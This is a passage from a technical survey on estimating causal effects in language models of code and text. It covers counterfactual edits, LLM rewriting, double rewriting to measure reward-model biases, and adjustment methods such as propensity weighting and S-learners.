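An intervention can change the probability of every token in a method, but a programmer learns little from a change in the probability of a fragment such as "ial". Palacio and colleagues therefore assign tokens to categories and average the probabilities within each category. If the model gives `for` a probability of 0.6 in one place and `while` 0.2 in another, the average for loops is 0.4. Each category's average is a separate outcome, so one intervention can have different effects on loops, operators and data types.

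The ten categories for Java are based on keywords and symbols. "Blocks", for instance, contains brackets and semicolons. The categories for Python are the 196 node types in a parser's grammar. Keywords are easier to look up, but a syntax tree also shows the role of tokens that are not keywords, such as parameter names.

Subwords do not always fit these categories. Palacio and colleagues found that their tokenizer sometimes split a keyword or merged several into one token. In an example from Li and colleagues, a tokenizer splits `.factorial` into ".factor" and "ial", so the first subword contains both a punctuation mark and the beginning of a name. The analyst can assign such a subword to one category or count it in both. Palacio and colleagues assigned tokens to a single category when grouping them by keyword, but allowed some overlap when grouping them by syntax-tree node.

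Either choice can produce an apparent effect when an edit changes the boundaries between subwords. Suppose the model assigns ".factor" a probability of 0.3 and then "ial" 0.9, for a combined probability of 0.27. After an edit inserts a space after the dot, the model assigns the dot 0.6 and " factorial" 0.45, which also multiply to 0.27. If the analyst classifies each subword by its first visible character, the score for punctuation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and the score for names halves from 0.9 to 0.45, even though the probability of the whole expression is unchanged. Adding up the surprisals over the whole expression would avoid this, but would no longer separate the dot from the name.

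### Edits chosen because they change the prediction

In all of these designs, the analyst decides what to change before seeing how the model responds. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) instead search for a small edit that reverses a particular prediction. They worked with classifiers at Facebook that review proposed code changes. In their main example, a classifier predicts that a change will slow the software down. Replacing the new call to `genHandle` with `genSimple` reverses the prediction, which points the programmer to that call.

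The search hides one token, uses a masked language model to generate plausible replacements, and runs the classifier on each resulting version of the code. If no replacement reverses the prediction, it extends the most promising candidates by replacing another token. When it changes a name, it changes every occurrence, because software engineers the researchers consulted found inconsistent renaming implausible and unhelpful.

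An adversarial example is also a small edit that reverses a prediction, but it leaves the correct answer the same, so the model is making a mistake. Cito and colleagues want edits that change the correct answer too and produce code a programmer would write. Replacing a returned value with the number 5 might reverse the prediction only because the code no longer makes sense. The algorithm cannot check the correct answer, so it relies on the classifier being accurate on natural code. If a programmer can see that the edit should have made no difference, this suggests that the original prediction was wrong.

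Three people at Facebook judged explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful, and in 26 cases they could tell whether the prediction was right. The researchers do not report how often people could tell without an explanation, so the second figure does not show how much the explanations helped.

A successful search finds a real effect of one edit on one prediction, but it gives little information about the average effect of a property. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible ways to rename a variable and only five reverse the prediction. The search would find one of the five, while choosing new names at random would reverse the prediction 0.5% of the time. A programmer who wants to know what to change may prefer the first result, but only the second measures how much the model's prediction depends on the name.

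## Constructing interventions on text

To change the service in a restaurant review from bad to good, somebody has to recognise every remark about it. A parser can find every loop in a program, but it can't find all of these remarks because they can be worded so differently. One diner calls the waiter rude, another writes that the drinks took forty minutes, and a third mentions only that they left no tip. There is also no test suite to check the edited review.

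Changing one concept in a text often changes others, because a single word can express several. Abraham and colleagues explain their dataset with an invented review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Here "excellent" praises both the food and the decor. Replacing it with "terrible" would make the review negative about both, and the "but" would no longer make sense.

### Word swaps and templates

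The easiest intervention is to replace one word with another from a list. In the lobster review, swapping "rude" for "friendly" changes the description of the service but not of the food or decor. However, the text now reads "but friendly waiter", which implies that friendliness is a drawback.

An analyst can write a template, such as "The waiter was ___ and the soup was ___", and fill the gaps from lists of words. If every combination appears equally often, the service and the food are uncorrelated, and changing only the service changes one known word. Stolfo and colleagues intervene this way on arithmetic problems, keeping the story the same and changing the numbers.

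A swap changes only the words on the list, so it would leave the forty-minute wait and the missing tip unchanged. Gat and colleagues add that keyword methods are hard to apply to other languages. Swaps therefore suit treatments that are surface features, such as a name, a pronoun or a number. If a swap turns "he" into "she" in a job application, the rest of the application may still suggest a man. Hardly anyone writes reviews like the templated one above, so an effect measured on templates may not hold for real reviews.

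### Edits by people

Abraham and colleagues gave real reviews from the booking site OpenTable to crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online for pay. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food negative or hiding any opinion of it, and had to keep everything else the same. For the lobster review, the goals lead to these edits:

| Goal | Edited review | Stars |
|---|---|---|
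| (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| Food negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| Food not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
| Ambiance negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 3 |
| Service positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| Noise negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

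The edits solve both problems with the word swap. To criticise only the lobster, the editor separately describes the decor as "excellent". When making the waiter friendly, the editor also changes "but" to "and".

Five workers then labelled each text on food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five gave it a star rating. The majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits. The researchers also use the labels to help detect unwanted changes, counting two versions of a review as a pair only if their labels differ on a single aspect.

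This check covers only the four aspects. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of eight pairs, one of which is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five workers thought the first was negative about the ambiance, and three thought the second did not reveal an opinion of it. The pair therefore counts as removing a complaint about ambiance, and the majority rating rises from one star to five. But the edit also reversed the opinion of the whole visit, so most of that rise probably has little to do with ambiance. In another pair, the editor replaced the remark that a restaurant was a hotel restaurant with one that it was "extremely loud."

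Many edits were also large. The researchers divided the number of characters changed by the length of the longer text. The distribution had peaks around 0.28 and 0.77. Deleting the mention of lobster from the invented review gives 0.27. At the second peak, the editor replaced or removed most of the text, which leaves much more room for accidental changes.

### Rewriting by a language model

The workers earned 25 cents per edit, and labelling cost extra. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, paid about $60 for GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. That is about an eighth of a cent per rewrite, or roughly 1/200 of the price of a human edit.

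The prompt must specify which concepts the language model should leave unchanged in the text. Gat and colleagues choose these concepts by applying Pearl's *back-door criterion* to a causal graph that the analyst draws beforehand. The criterion requires a set of variables that includes no effects of the treatment and blocks every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment.

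In the causal graph for restaurant reviews, the four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise) share an unobserved common cause. For instance, an expensive restaurant may have both better food and better service. A prompt that changes the service should therefore hold the other three aspects fixed, but not the star rating, because the service affects the rating. If a model had to make the waiter friendly and keep the rating at four stars, it might make the food worse to compensate.

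Mediators require a decision about which effect to estimate. Gat and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who writes to an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and the cough can itself make the throat sore. They asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for two kinds of rewrite:

| Effect wanted | Instruction besides weakening the cough | What changed in the two rewrites |
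|---|---|---|
| Direct | Keep taste and throat fixed | Only the cough |
| Total | Keep taste fixed; the cough could affect the throat | The cough in both, and the throat clearly in only one |

The two rewrites for the total effect differ because a milder cough may or may not ease the throat. Each rewrite shows only one possible outcome, so the researchers generate several, run the model being explained on each, and average the changes in its prediction.

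The average over the rewrites is correct only if they ease the sore throat as often as a milder cough really would. Suppose a classifier's probability for some disease falls by 0.1 if only the cough improves and by 0.3 if the throat improves too. If half of the rewrites ease the throat, the average fall is 0.2. If a milder cough would ease the throat 80% of the time, the average should be 0.26. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may get this proportion wrong and suggest reweighting the rewrites, but the analyst would need to know the true proportion to do so.

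Some rewrites fail, for instance by changing the food along with the service. The researchers therefore train *concept predictors*, small classifiers that each recognise the value of one concept, and discard a rewrite if a predictor indicates that a concept changed when it should have stayed fixed. They describe this filter for rewrites used as training data for a matching method, but an analyst could also apply it to rewrites used directly as explanations. Like the human labels, the filter can miss unintended changes, because it checks only concepts that have a trained predictor.

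It is less clear how much the causal instructions help. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on synthetic job applications and concluded that the best one names the confounders as fixed and the mediators as free to change. In their results, however, a prompt called "Fix All" did slightly better on both accuracy measures. Despite its name, that prompt, as printed, lists every concept and tells the model that some may need adjusting, so the model decides which to change. The comparison covers only one dataset and three explained models, and the differences are small. It supports only the conclusion that mentioning the other concepts works better than mentioning just the one to be changed.

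### Generating both versions from a causal model

A human or AI editor has to guess how a text would have differed under an intervention. Toker and colleagues avoid guessing about the concepts by generating the original text from a structural causal model that they wrote. They first draw the noise terms and compute each concept's value, causes before effects.

They then draw a *template*, which provides the structure of the text, and a *persona*, which provides details about its author. For interviews with nurses, the template is a series of questions in random order, and the persona is three "fun facts" about the nurse. For job applications, the researchers made 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements. GPT-4o writes the text from the template, the persona and the concept values, but is not given the causal graph.

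To produce the counterfactual, the researchers follow Pearl's three-step procedure. They keep all of the noise, including the template and persona, unchanged. They set one concept to a new value. Then they recompute every concept that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes the text again. They can carry out the first step exactly because they recorded the noise when they drew it, whereas the noise behind a real review is unknown.

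The interviews in which a nurse changes from male to female and moves from psychiatry to intensive care are an example. The model codes gender as 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and department as 0 for family practice, 1 for intensive care, 2 for psychiatry and 3 for emergency. Race also enters the equation, but its code for this nurse, who is African American, is 0. That leaves

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 + noise,

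rounded to the nearest whole number between 0 and 3. If the noise was 0.7, the man scores 1.6, which rounds to psychiatry, and the woman scores 1.1, which rounds to intensive care. If it had been 0.3, their scores would have been 1.2 and 0.7, and both would have worked in intensive care. So the same change of gender moves some nurses to another department and not others. Gender also influences the nurse's licence and seniority in this model, but in this pair neither changes.

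GPT-4o writes at a *temperature* of zero, so it always chooses the most probable next token. At a higher temperature it would pick tokens partly at random, adding a noise term that the researchers could neither record nor hold fixed. Running the same prompt twice could then produce two different stories, and the explained model might score them differently even though no concept had changed. Toker and colleagues report that random sampling often led to an entirely new narrative when only one concept differed. As alternatives, they mention averaging over several counterfactuals or using a decoding method that controls the random choices.

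Always choosing the most probable token would, on its own, produce only one text for each combination of concept values, and these texts would all tell much the same story. The templates and personas add variety. With 990 personas and 1,235 templates, each combination of concept values in the job applications has more than 1.2 million possible texts.

The researchers call the resulting counterfactuals "silver" to acknowledge that the texts and the process that generated them are synthetic. Relative to that process, the counterfactuals are "gold", meaning exactly correct, because GPT-4o is part of the process and everything else about it is known.

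The exactness is also a matter of definition. At temperature zero, the same prompt always leads to the same text, but similar prompts can lead to dissimilar texts, because once one token differs, every later token may differ too. In the nurse interviews, for example, the man first trained as a registered nurse and then chose the more junior role of licensed practical nurse, while the woman trained for the junior role from the start. Two of the interviewer's questions also come in a different order. The structural model does not connect gender to either change.

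Such drift can affect the prediction. In one pair of job applications, the applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, but the new version also says that she has led teams and made a client's brand more visible. A screening model might well score her higher for the leadership alone. By the researchers' definition, that increase is part of the effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o added the leadership claim in response to the changed status, but someone checking the screening model for bias against poorer applicants would not count it.

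Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of the texts. They found that 94% of the concept values were stated or implied on average, but only 85% in the job applications. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If an application never reveals the applicant's race, changing the race can affect the prediction only through other differences between the texts. The 13 people also rated how plausible it was that the same person could have written both versions in parallel worlds. The average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and job applications again scored lowest, at 4.1.

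### Side effects of rewriting

A language model that edits a text also makes accidental changes, even if the prompt forbids them. Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to alter one attribute of a text and nothing else. It changed the attribute but nearly always corrected typos as well. When asked only to make a film review start with a vowel, it changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend".

Sometimes the model instead changes too little. One reviewer called a film the worst and, out of kindness, gave it 2 points instead of 1. When GPT-4o made the review positive, it changed "worst" to "best" but left the score at 2.

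Averaging over several rewrites removes only random errors. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as one whose error is zero on average, and they need this condition to prove that such counterfactuals rank effects correctly. If every rewrite also corrects the typos in the original text, the average has the same bias no matter how many rewrites it includes.

Reber and colleagues studied the problem with *reward models*, which score a response to a prompt and which developers use to train language models towards responses that people prefer. The outcome is therefore a single score. In one test, the treatment was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter to its score. The researchers added typos, but only to reviews that did start with one. One of these reviews received the following scores:

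| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The typos lower the review's score by 2 points. GPT-4o removed them while changing the first word, so comparing the original with the rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

### Rewriting the rewrite

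The last row of the table shows the remedy. GPT-4o rewrites its own rewrite to restore the attribute's original value, and the analyst compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the difference is zero, which is correct.

In symbols, let R(y) be the reward for text y, and let Re(y, w) be the text after a rewrite that sets the attribute to w. For a text that has the attribute, Reber and colleagues estimate its effect as

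R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for a text that lacks it as

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both formulas use the original text only as the starting point. The researchers average the effects for the two kinds of text separately because the effects can differ, as they did between repairing bugs and adding them. The average treatment effect is the mean of these two averages, weighted by the number of texts of each kind.

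They prove that the estimates are correct on average, and converge on the true effects as the number of texts grows, if two assumptions hold. The first is that accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction fits this assumption well, since GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way the attribute changes. Changes in length may not fit it when the attribute is helpfulness. If the rewriter adds sentences to make a response more helpful and cuts them to make it less helpful, the second rewrite does not undo the difference in length, and the estimate for helpfulness will include the effect of length. An analyst might accept this, reasoning that a more helpful answer has to contain more. In that case length is a mediator rather than an accidental change, and the analyst should state this in the prompt.

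The assumption also fails if accidental changes accumulate. Suppose each rewrite makes a text slightly longer, and this alone makes the second rewrite score 0.2 points higher than the first. The estimated effect is then 0.2 too high for texts that originally had the attribute, because their second rewrite restores it, and 0.2 too low for the others, because their second rewrite removes it. If the two groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the overall average, but each group's average is still wrong.

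The second assumption is that the effects of the attribute and the accidental changes add up without interacting. Suppose praise raises the reward by 1 point in a tidy review but makes no difference in one full of typos. The method compares tidy versions, so it would report an effect of 1 point even for a set of reviews full of typos, where the true effect is zero. Double rewriting is also better suited to estimating average effects than to explaining a single prediction, because it replaces the actual text with a cleaned-up version.

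Reber and colleagues do not think the assumptions are necessary. Their proof is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give correct estimates in principle, and they rely on experiments to show that this happens in practice. As they added more typos to the reviews starting with a vowel, the simple difference in average rewards and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

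Their other test with a roughly known answer replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and used the length of a film review as the treatment, which should hardly affect the classifier's output. The researchers selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple difference in averages followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

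Both tests support the method, although the first is a favourable case because a corrected typo stays corrected. Rewriting each text twice and comparing the rewards with those of the originals is a check that works on any dataset. If the rewrites were perfect, the two sets of rewards would have the same distribution. When the researchers did this for sentiment in a set of chatbot responses, the distribution shifted, so a single rewrite would not have been a clean counterfactual. The check can reveal accidental changes, but not whether they depend on the direction of the rewrite.

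For several leading reward models, a simple comparison of averages made the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness look much larger than the method estimated, and the effect of sentiment look smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" many researchers have worried about, in which reward models favour long answers, may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including its preference for length. Reber and colleagues estimate that it improved on the earlier model less than the simple comparison suggested, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

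The finding about length concerns only the effect of extra words, because the rewriter had instructions to change nothing else. Long answers in ordinary data probably also contain more information. A reward model that ignores padding could still give them higher scores for their content, and a language model trained on those scores might learn to write at length. The researchers leave open how the effects they measured carry over to the behaviour of a language model trained with the reward.

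## Estimating effects from existing examples

Analysts often have many examples with a property and many without it, but no pairs that differ only in that property. The buggy and correct methods in a collection may come from different projects, and reviews that praise the food usually describe different restaurants from reviews that criticise it. Running the explained model on an example gives the outcome only under the treatment that example already has, so the analyst has to use other examples to estimate the outcome under the other treatment.

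The simplest estimate is the average outcome of the treated examples minus that of the untreated ones. Abraham and colleagues include it as a baseline and note that it does not control for confounders. For the earlier mix of long and short methods, this estimate is 0.76 bits, although the ATE is 0.10.

### Three assumptions

Let Y(1) and Y(0) be an example's potential outcomes with and without the treatment, T the treatment it actually has, and Z its confounders. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, list the standard assumptions:

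| Assumption | Condition | How it could fail for code |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If T = t, then Y = Y(t) | "Has a bug" covers wrong operators and missing checks, which have different effects |
| Unconfoundedness | (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T, given Z | Old code has more bugs and stranger names, and nobody recorded its age |
| Overlap | 0 < P(T = 1) < 1, given any value of Z | Every method over 200 lines has a bug |

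The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Unconfoundedness is the textbook form of the ignorability condition, which Palacio and colleagues write differently. It allows bugs to affect the loss because it concerns the potential outcomes rather than the observed outcome.

The data can show that overlap fails, but not that unconfoundedness holds.

### Which variables to adjust for

The back-door criterion applies here as it did to rewriting prompts. Z must block every path that starts with an arrow into the treatment, such as bug ← length → loss, and must not include anything the treatment affects. Adjusting for a variable on such a path blocks it, unless that variable is a collider. A path with a collider is already blocked, but adjusting for the collider or anything it affects can open it.

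Adjusting for length blocks the confounding path in the example, but length becomes a mediator if a fix adds lines. Palacio and colleagues calculate all 16 of their confounders, such as lines of code and complexity, from the code, so a fix can change them too. Adjusting for the ones it changes removes part of the effect from the estimate.

Suppose that each line adds 10 bits to a method's total loss, and that fixing a bug adds a line but otherwise lowers the loss by 4 bits. The fix then raises the total loss by 6 bits. If the analyst compares only methods with the same number of lines, the fixed methods have a loss 4 bits lower, so adjusting for length reverses the sign of the estimate. The −4 is a direct effect, which may be of interest, but the effect of fixing the bug also includes the added line.

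Even the estimate of the direct effect can be wrong. If unfamiliar libraries make methods both longer and harder to predict, length is a collider between the fix and the library. Among methods of the same length, buggy ones are more likely to use an unfamiliar library, since some fixed ones are long only because of the fix. This makes the fix look more helpful than it is.

The solution is to measure length before the fix and use that value for both versions. BuggyTB contains a buggy and a fixed version of each method, so the two groups would then have the same distribution of lengths, and there would be no confounding by length to remove.

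### Strata and propensity scores

*Stratified adjustment* applies the adjustment formula directly. The analyst divides the examples into groups with the same Z, subtracts the untreated mean from the treated mean in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each by the group's share of all examples. This fails when there are too many groups. Splitting each of Palacio and colleagues' 16 confounders into just "high" and "low" gives 65,536 groups, more than the 64,722 methods in BuggyTB.

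The *propensity score*, e(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z), reduces all the confounders to one number. If adjusting for Z removes confounding, so does adjusting for e(Z). If the example has 100 buggy and 100 correct methods, the score is 0.8 for long methods and 0.2 for short ones.

For binary treatments, Palacio and colleagues use *propensity score matching*, which pairs each treated example with an untreated one that has a similar score. Matching every buggy method to a correct one gives 0.16 bits, the effect on methods that have bugs. Matching every correct method to a buggy one gives 0.04 bits, and the ATE is the average of the two. Matches can be scarce. There are only 20 correct long methods for 80 buggy ones, so each correct one must be used four times, and a single unusual one can distort the result.

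*Inverse propensity weighting* keeps every example, but gives more weight to those whose treatment was unlikely. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, write the estimate as

ATE ≈ (1/n) Σ [t·y / e(z) − (1 − t)·y / (1 − e(z))],

where n is the number of examples. For the 200 methods, the calculation is:

| Methods | Number | Loss | Weight | Weighted total |
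|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy, long | 80 | 2.2 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 220 |
| Buggy, short | 20 | 1.0 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Correct, long | 20 | 2.0 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 200 |
| Correct, short | 80 | 1.0 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

The buggy methods total 320 bits and the correct ones 300. Dividing each total by 200 gives 1.60 and 1.50, so the ATE is 0.10 bits, as it should be.

Weighting becomes unstable when propensity scores approach 0 or 1. If only one long method in 100 were correct, it would have a weight of 100, and the estimate would depend heavily on that method. Analysts often drop examples with extreme scores, which changes the population, or limit the scores to between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, which introduces bias.

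### Regression and instruments

For graded treatments, such as the edit distance between two clones, Palacio and colleagues use *linear regression*. The analyst fits

Y = a + bT + cZ

and interprets b as the effect of one more unit of treatment. This assumes that every unit has the same effect. If the first 20 edits change the loss and further edits do not, b is too small for the early edits and too large for the later ones. The regression also gives an answer when overlap fails. If every long method had a bug, it would extrapolate from short methods to predict how long correct ones would do.

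The coefficient b may not equal the ATE even for a binary treatment. Suppose long and short methods are equally common, and half the long ones have bugs but only a tenth of the short ones do. The ATE is still 0.10 bits, but b is about 0.15, because regression gives more weight to groups with a more even mix of treated and untreated examples.

All of these methods require a record of the confounders. An *instrument* can make up for a missing one. This is a variable I that influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and has no causes in common with the outcome. For a binary instrument, the estimate is

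(E[Y | I = 1] − E[Y | I = 0]) / (E[T | I = 1] − E[T | I = 0]).

For example, a tool might try to insert bugs into correct code. An analyst runs it on a random half of the methods, and it succeeds on 40% of the methods in that half. If the average loss in that half is 0.04 bits higher than in the other half, the estimated effect of a bug is 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.10 bits for the kind of method in which the tool succeeds. The estimate could be wrong if the tool also reformats the code, because the new format could affect the loss by itself. If the tool succeeded on only 1% of methods, dividing by 0.01 would multiply any chance difference between the halves by 100.

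Palacio and colleagues treat the number of subwords as a confounder when they study bugs, but as an instrument when they study clones. The second choice is hard to defend. They sum cross-entropy over tokens, so the number of subwords probably affects the outcome directly. They also report only a subtle correlation between this number and the treatment, which makes it a weak instrument.

### The S-learner

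The *S-learner* fits a single model, μ(z, t), that predicts the outcome from the treatment and all the other features. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, define its estimate of the CATE as

CATE(z) ≈ μ(z, 1) − μ(z, 0).

Averaging this over the dataset gives the ATE. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* notes that epidemiologists know the method as g-computation.

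Abraham and colleagues explain a classifier of restaurant reviews by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. To estimate how better food would affect a prediction, they change the food label and take the difference between the regression's outputs before and after, without having to write a new review. If a review has no labels, another model predicts them.

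The result depends on the kind of model. In the code example, an S-learner that adds up one term for bugs and one for length gives an effect of 0.10 bits for every method. This is the correct ATE, but it is wrong for both long and short methods. As *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) points out, a linear S-learner needs interaction terms for effects to vary. With one for long buggy methods, the model becomes

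loss = 1.0 + 1.0 × long + 0.2 × long × buggy,

and gives the correct CATEs of 0.20 and 0.

Because the treatment is just another input, the model may not use it, a problem that *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) also mentions. A decision tree with only one split would split on the method's length, which predicts the loss far better than bugs do, and would therefore estimate that bugs have no effect. This is mainly a risk when effects are small. In an example by Künzel and colleagues where the treatment strongly predicted the outcome, 97.5% of the trees in a random forest split on the treatment first.

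The *T-learner* avoids the problem by fitting separate models to the treated and untreated examples. However, differences between the two models can be mistaken for differences in the effect across examples. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated examples, many untreated ones and a true effect of 1 everywhere. A straight line is a sensible fit to the treated examples and a function with jumps suits the untreated ones, so the estimated effect jumps too. In their simulations, neither method was always better.

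An S-learner that takes every concept as an input estimates the effect of one concept while holding the others fixed. That is appropriate for the four aspects of a restaurant if they do not influence one another. In the synthetic job applications, gender influences education and experience, so the S-learner would leave out any effect of gender that passes through them.

Analysts can also combine a model of the outcome with propensity scores. The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the outcome model's estimate and uses weighting to correct its errors:

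ATE ≈ (1/n) Σ [μ(z, 1) − μ(z, 0) + t·(y − μ(z, 1)) / e(z) − (1 − t)·(y − μ(z, 0)) / (1 − e(z))].

With enough data it gives the right answer if either model is correct, but it still becomes unstable when the scores are extreme.

### Why adjusting for the whole text fails

Four labels leave out most of what a review contains, such as its length, its dialect and the type of restaurant. An analyst might therefore adjust for an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the whole text. But the text includes the treatment, so, as Gui and Veitch (2022) point out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, the probability of the treatment given the full text is always 0 or 1. For example, an analyst studying the effect of politeness can't find a polite email and a rude email with identical wording to compare.

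Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove a limit on how much overlap can remain in *The Confounder Trap*. If R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the embedding, the share of texts with propensity scores between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. So if a classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of the texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

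Overlap can also fail when the text does not contain the treatment. In a simulation by Zhang and Cai, a single confounder determined the chance of treatment, and the treated and untreated groups overlapped well. But the analyst could observe the confounder only through many noisy proxies, much like the words of a text. As the number of proxies grew, more of the estimated propensity scores came close to 0 or 1. Zhang and Cai propose adjusting for a small selection of tokens instead.

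Leaving out the propensity score does not solve the problem, because a model that predicts the outcome from the text can ignore the treatment label. Gui and Veitch tested this approach on Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, and gave the model separate outputs for treated and untreated reviews so that it could not ignore the label. The true effect was 0 or 1, and the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 across eight settings. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time.

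They then replaced the text with two numbers, the predicted outcome with the treatment and the predicted outcome without it. These numbers keep the information that predicts the outcome and should discard information that only identifies the treatment. The average error fell to between 0.002 and 0.11, and the intervals contained the true effect 57–87% of the time, which is much better though still short of 95%. But when Neubrander and colleagues tried the method on other Amazon reviews, only 2–6% of the texts had scores between 0.1 and 0.9, so the learned representation still contained information that identified the treatment.

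### Removing the treatment from the text

Neubrander and colleagues instead remove the words that define the treatment before they compute the representation. If the treatment is positive or negative sentiment, "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" become the same text, while "book" remains as a possible confounder. They ran 1,000 simulations with topic models, which summarise a text by how much of it belongs to each topic. Removing the words reduced the share of texts with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 99.98% to 1.7%. The true effect was 0.5, and the bias of the weighted estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.009. The unadjusted difference had a bias of 0.11.

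They also tried erasing everything in the representation that a linear classifier could use to predict the treatment. This restored overlap, but the estimate had the same bias as the unadjusted difference. Confounders also predict the treatment, so the erasure removes them too. In the code example, it would remove length.

Masking requires a list of the words that define the treatment. It is proven to preserve overlap only when these words are deleted. With large language models, Neubrander and colleagues instead replace the words with a mask token to preserve word order, so the guarantee no longer holds. In their tests on Amazon reviews with a yes-or-no outcome, masking reduced the bias from 0.15 to 0.03 when confounding was weak and from 0.23 to 0.10 when it was strong.

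In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate the texts themselves. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They choose a feature that people can interpret, such as insults, and strengthen it while the language model writes a reply to a political advertisement or a public comment. They count the fifth of replies in which the feature was strongest as treated and the fifth in which it was weakest as untreated.

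This *steering* has side effects. In one example, a resident asks a city council to ban leaf blowers. The model's reply supports the ban without steering, but when the insult feature is turned up, it mocks the resident and dismisses the request, so steering changes the reply's position as well as its tone.

An embedding of the reply would capture its position, but it also predicts the treatment almost perfectly. Feldman and colleagues therefore *residualise* the embedding by predicting each of its numbers from the treatment and keeping only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. They prove that adjusting for these residuals leaves a bias of at most 2Lδ. δ measures how much the rest of the text still differs between treated and untreated replies with the same residuals, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to such differences.

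In their simulations, residualising gave much less bias than adjusting for the full embedding. But they generated the outcomes from the residuals, which have the same average in both groups. When the outcome was a linear function of the residuals, even the unadjusted difference between groups would have been about right, so these simulations hardly test whether the method removes confounding.

Residualising can discard confounders, just as erasure does. Suppose an analyst codes length as 1 for long methods and 0 for short ones, and the average is 0.8 for buggy methods and 0.2 for correct ones. Subtracting each group's average makes the two groups look equally long, so a linear regression on bugs and residual length gives the unadjusted gap of 0.76 bits. The proof allows this because δ is large when the groups still differ in a confounder.

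*Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem at the retailer JD.com, where the treatment is a discount. If someone adds "clearance" to a product's title after deciding on the discount, a model can learn to rely on that word, which will be missing when the next discount is decided. The paper adds a training penalty that increases the better the model's internal representation predicts the treatment.

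The company had assigned the discounts at random, so the penalty could not remove any confounders, though it might in observational data. The researchers ranked products by how much a discount should raise sales. The advantage of the top 30% over the average product was 0.258 with the penalty and 0.106 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

### When the outcome is a model's output

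These studies of text estimate effects on outcomes such as sales or a company's response to a complaint, not on a language model's predictions. A company's response may depend on factors the complaint does not mention, such as how busy its staff are. When the outcome is instead the output of a deterministic model that receives only the text, nothing can influence that output except through the text, so the full text captures all confounding.

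Overlap still fails because the full text determines the treatment. The analyst has to separate the treatment from the rest of the text, which is easier for some properties than others. A parser can strip every comment from a piece of code before the analyst computes an embedding, but a bug is harder to separate because no list of words defines it.

The explained model's internal representation is a mediator, because the treatment affects the output through it. Since the representation contains everything that determines the output, adjusting for all of it would remove the whole effect.

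Researchers can run the explained model on both versions of a text, so even a few edited pairs can show whether an estimate from unpaired examples is close to the measured effect.

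## Testing a causal estimate

An analyst can check a predictive model on examples it has not seen, but there is usually no right answer to check an estimated effect against. Sharma and Kiciman (2020), in *DoWhy*, present a Python library that includes *refutation tests* for this reason. Each test changes the data or the causal graph in a way that should leave a sound estimate about the same or reduce it to zero. Palacio and colleagues use four of them in do_code:

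| Test | What the analyst does | What a sound estimate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random common cause | Adds random numbers as an extra confounder | Stay the same |
| Unobserved common cause | Simulates a hidden variable that influences treatment and outcome | Change only a little |
| Placebo | Replaces the treatment with random values | Fall to zero |
| Random subset | Repeats the estimate on part of the data | Stay the same |

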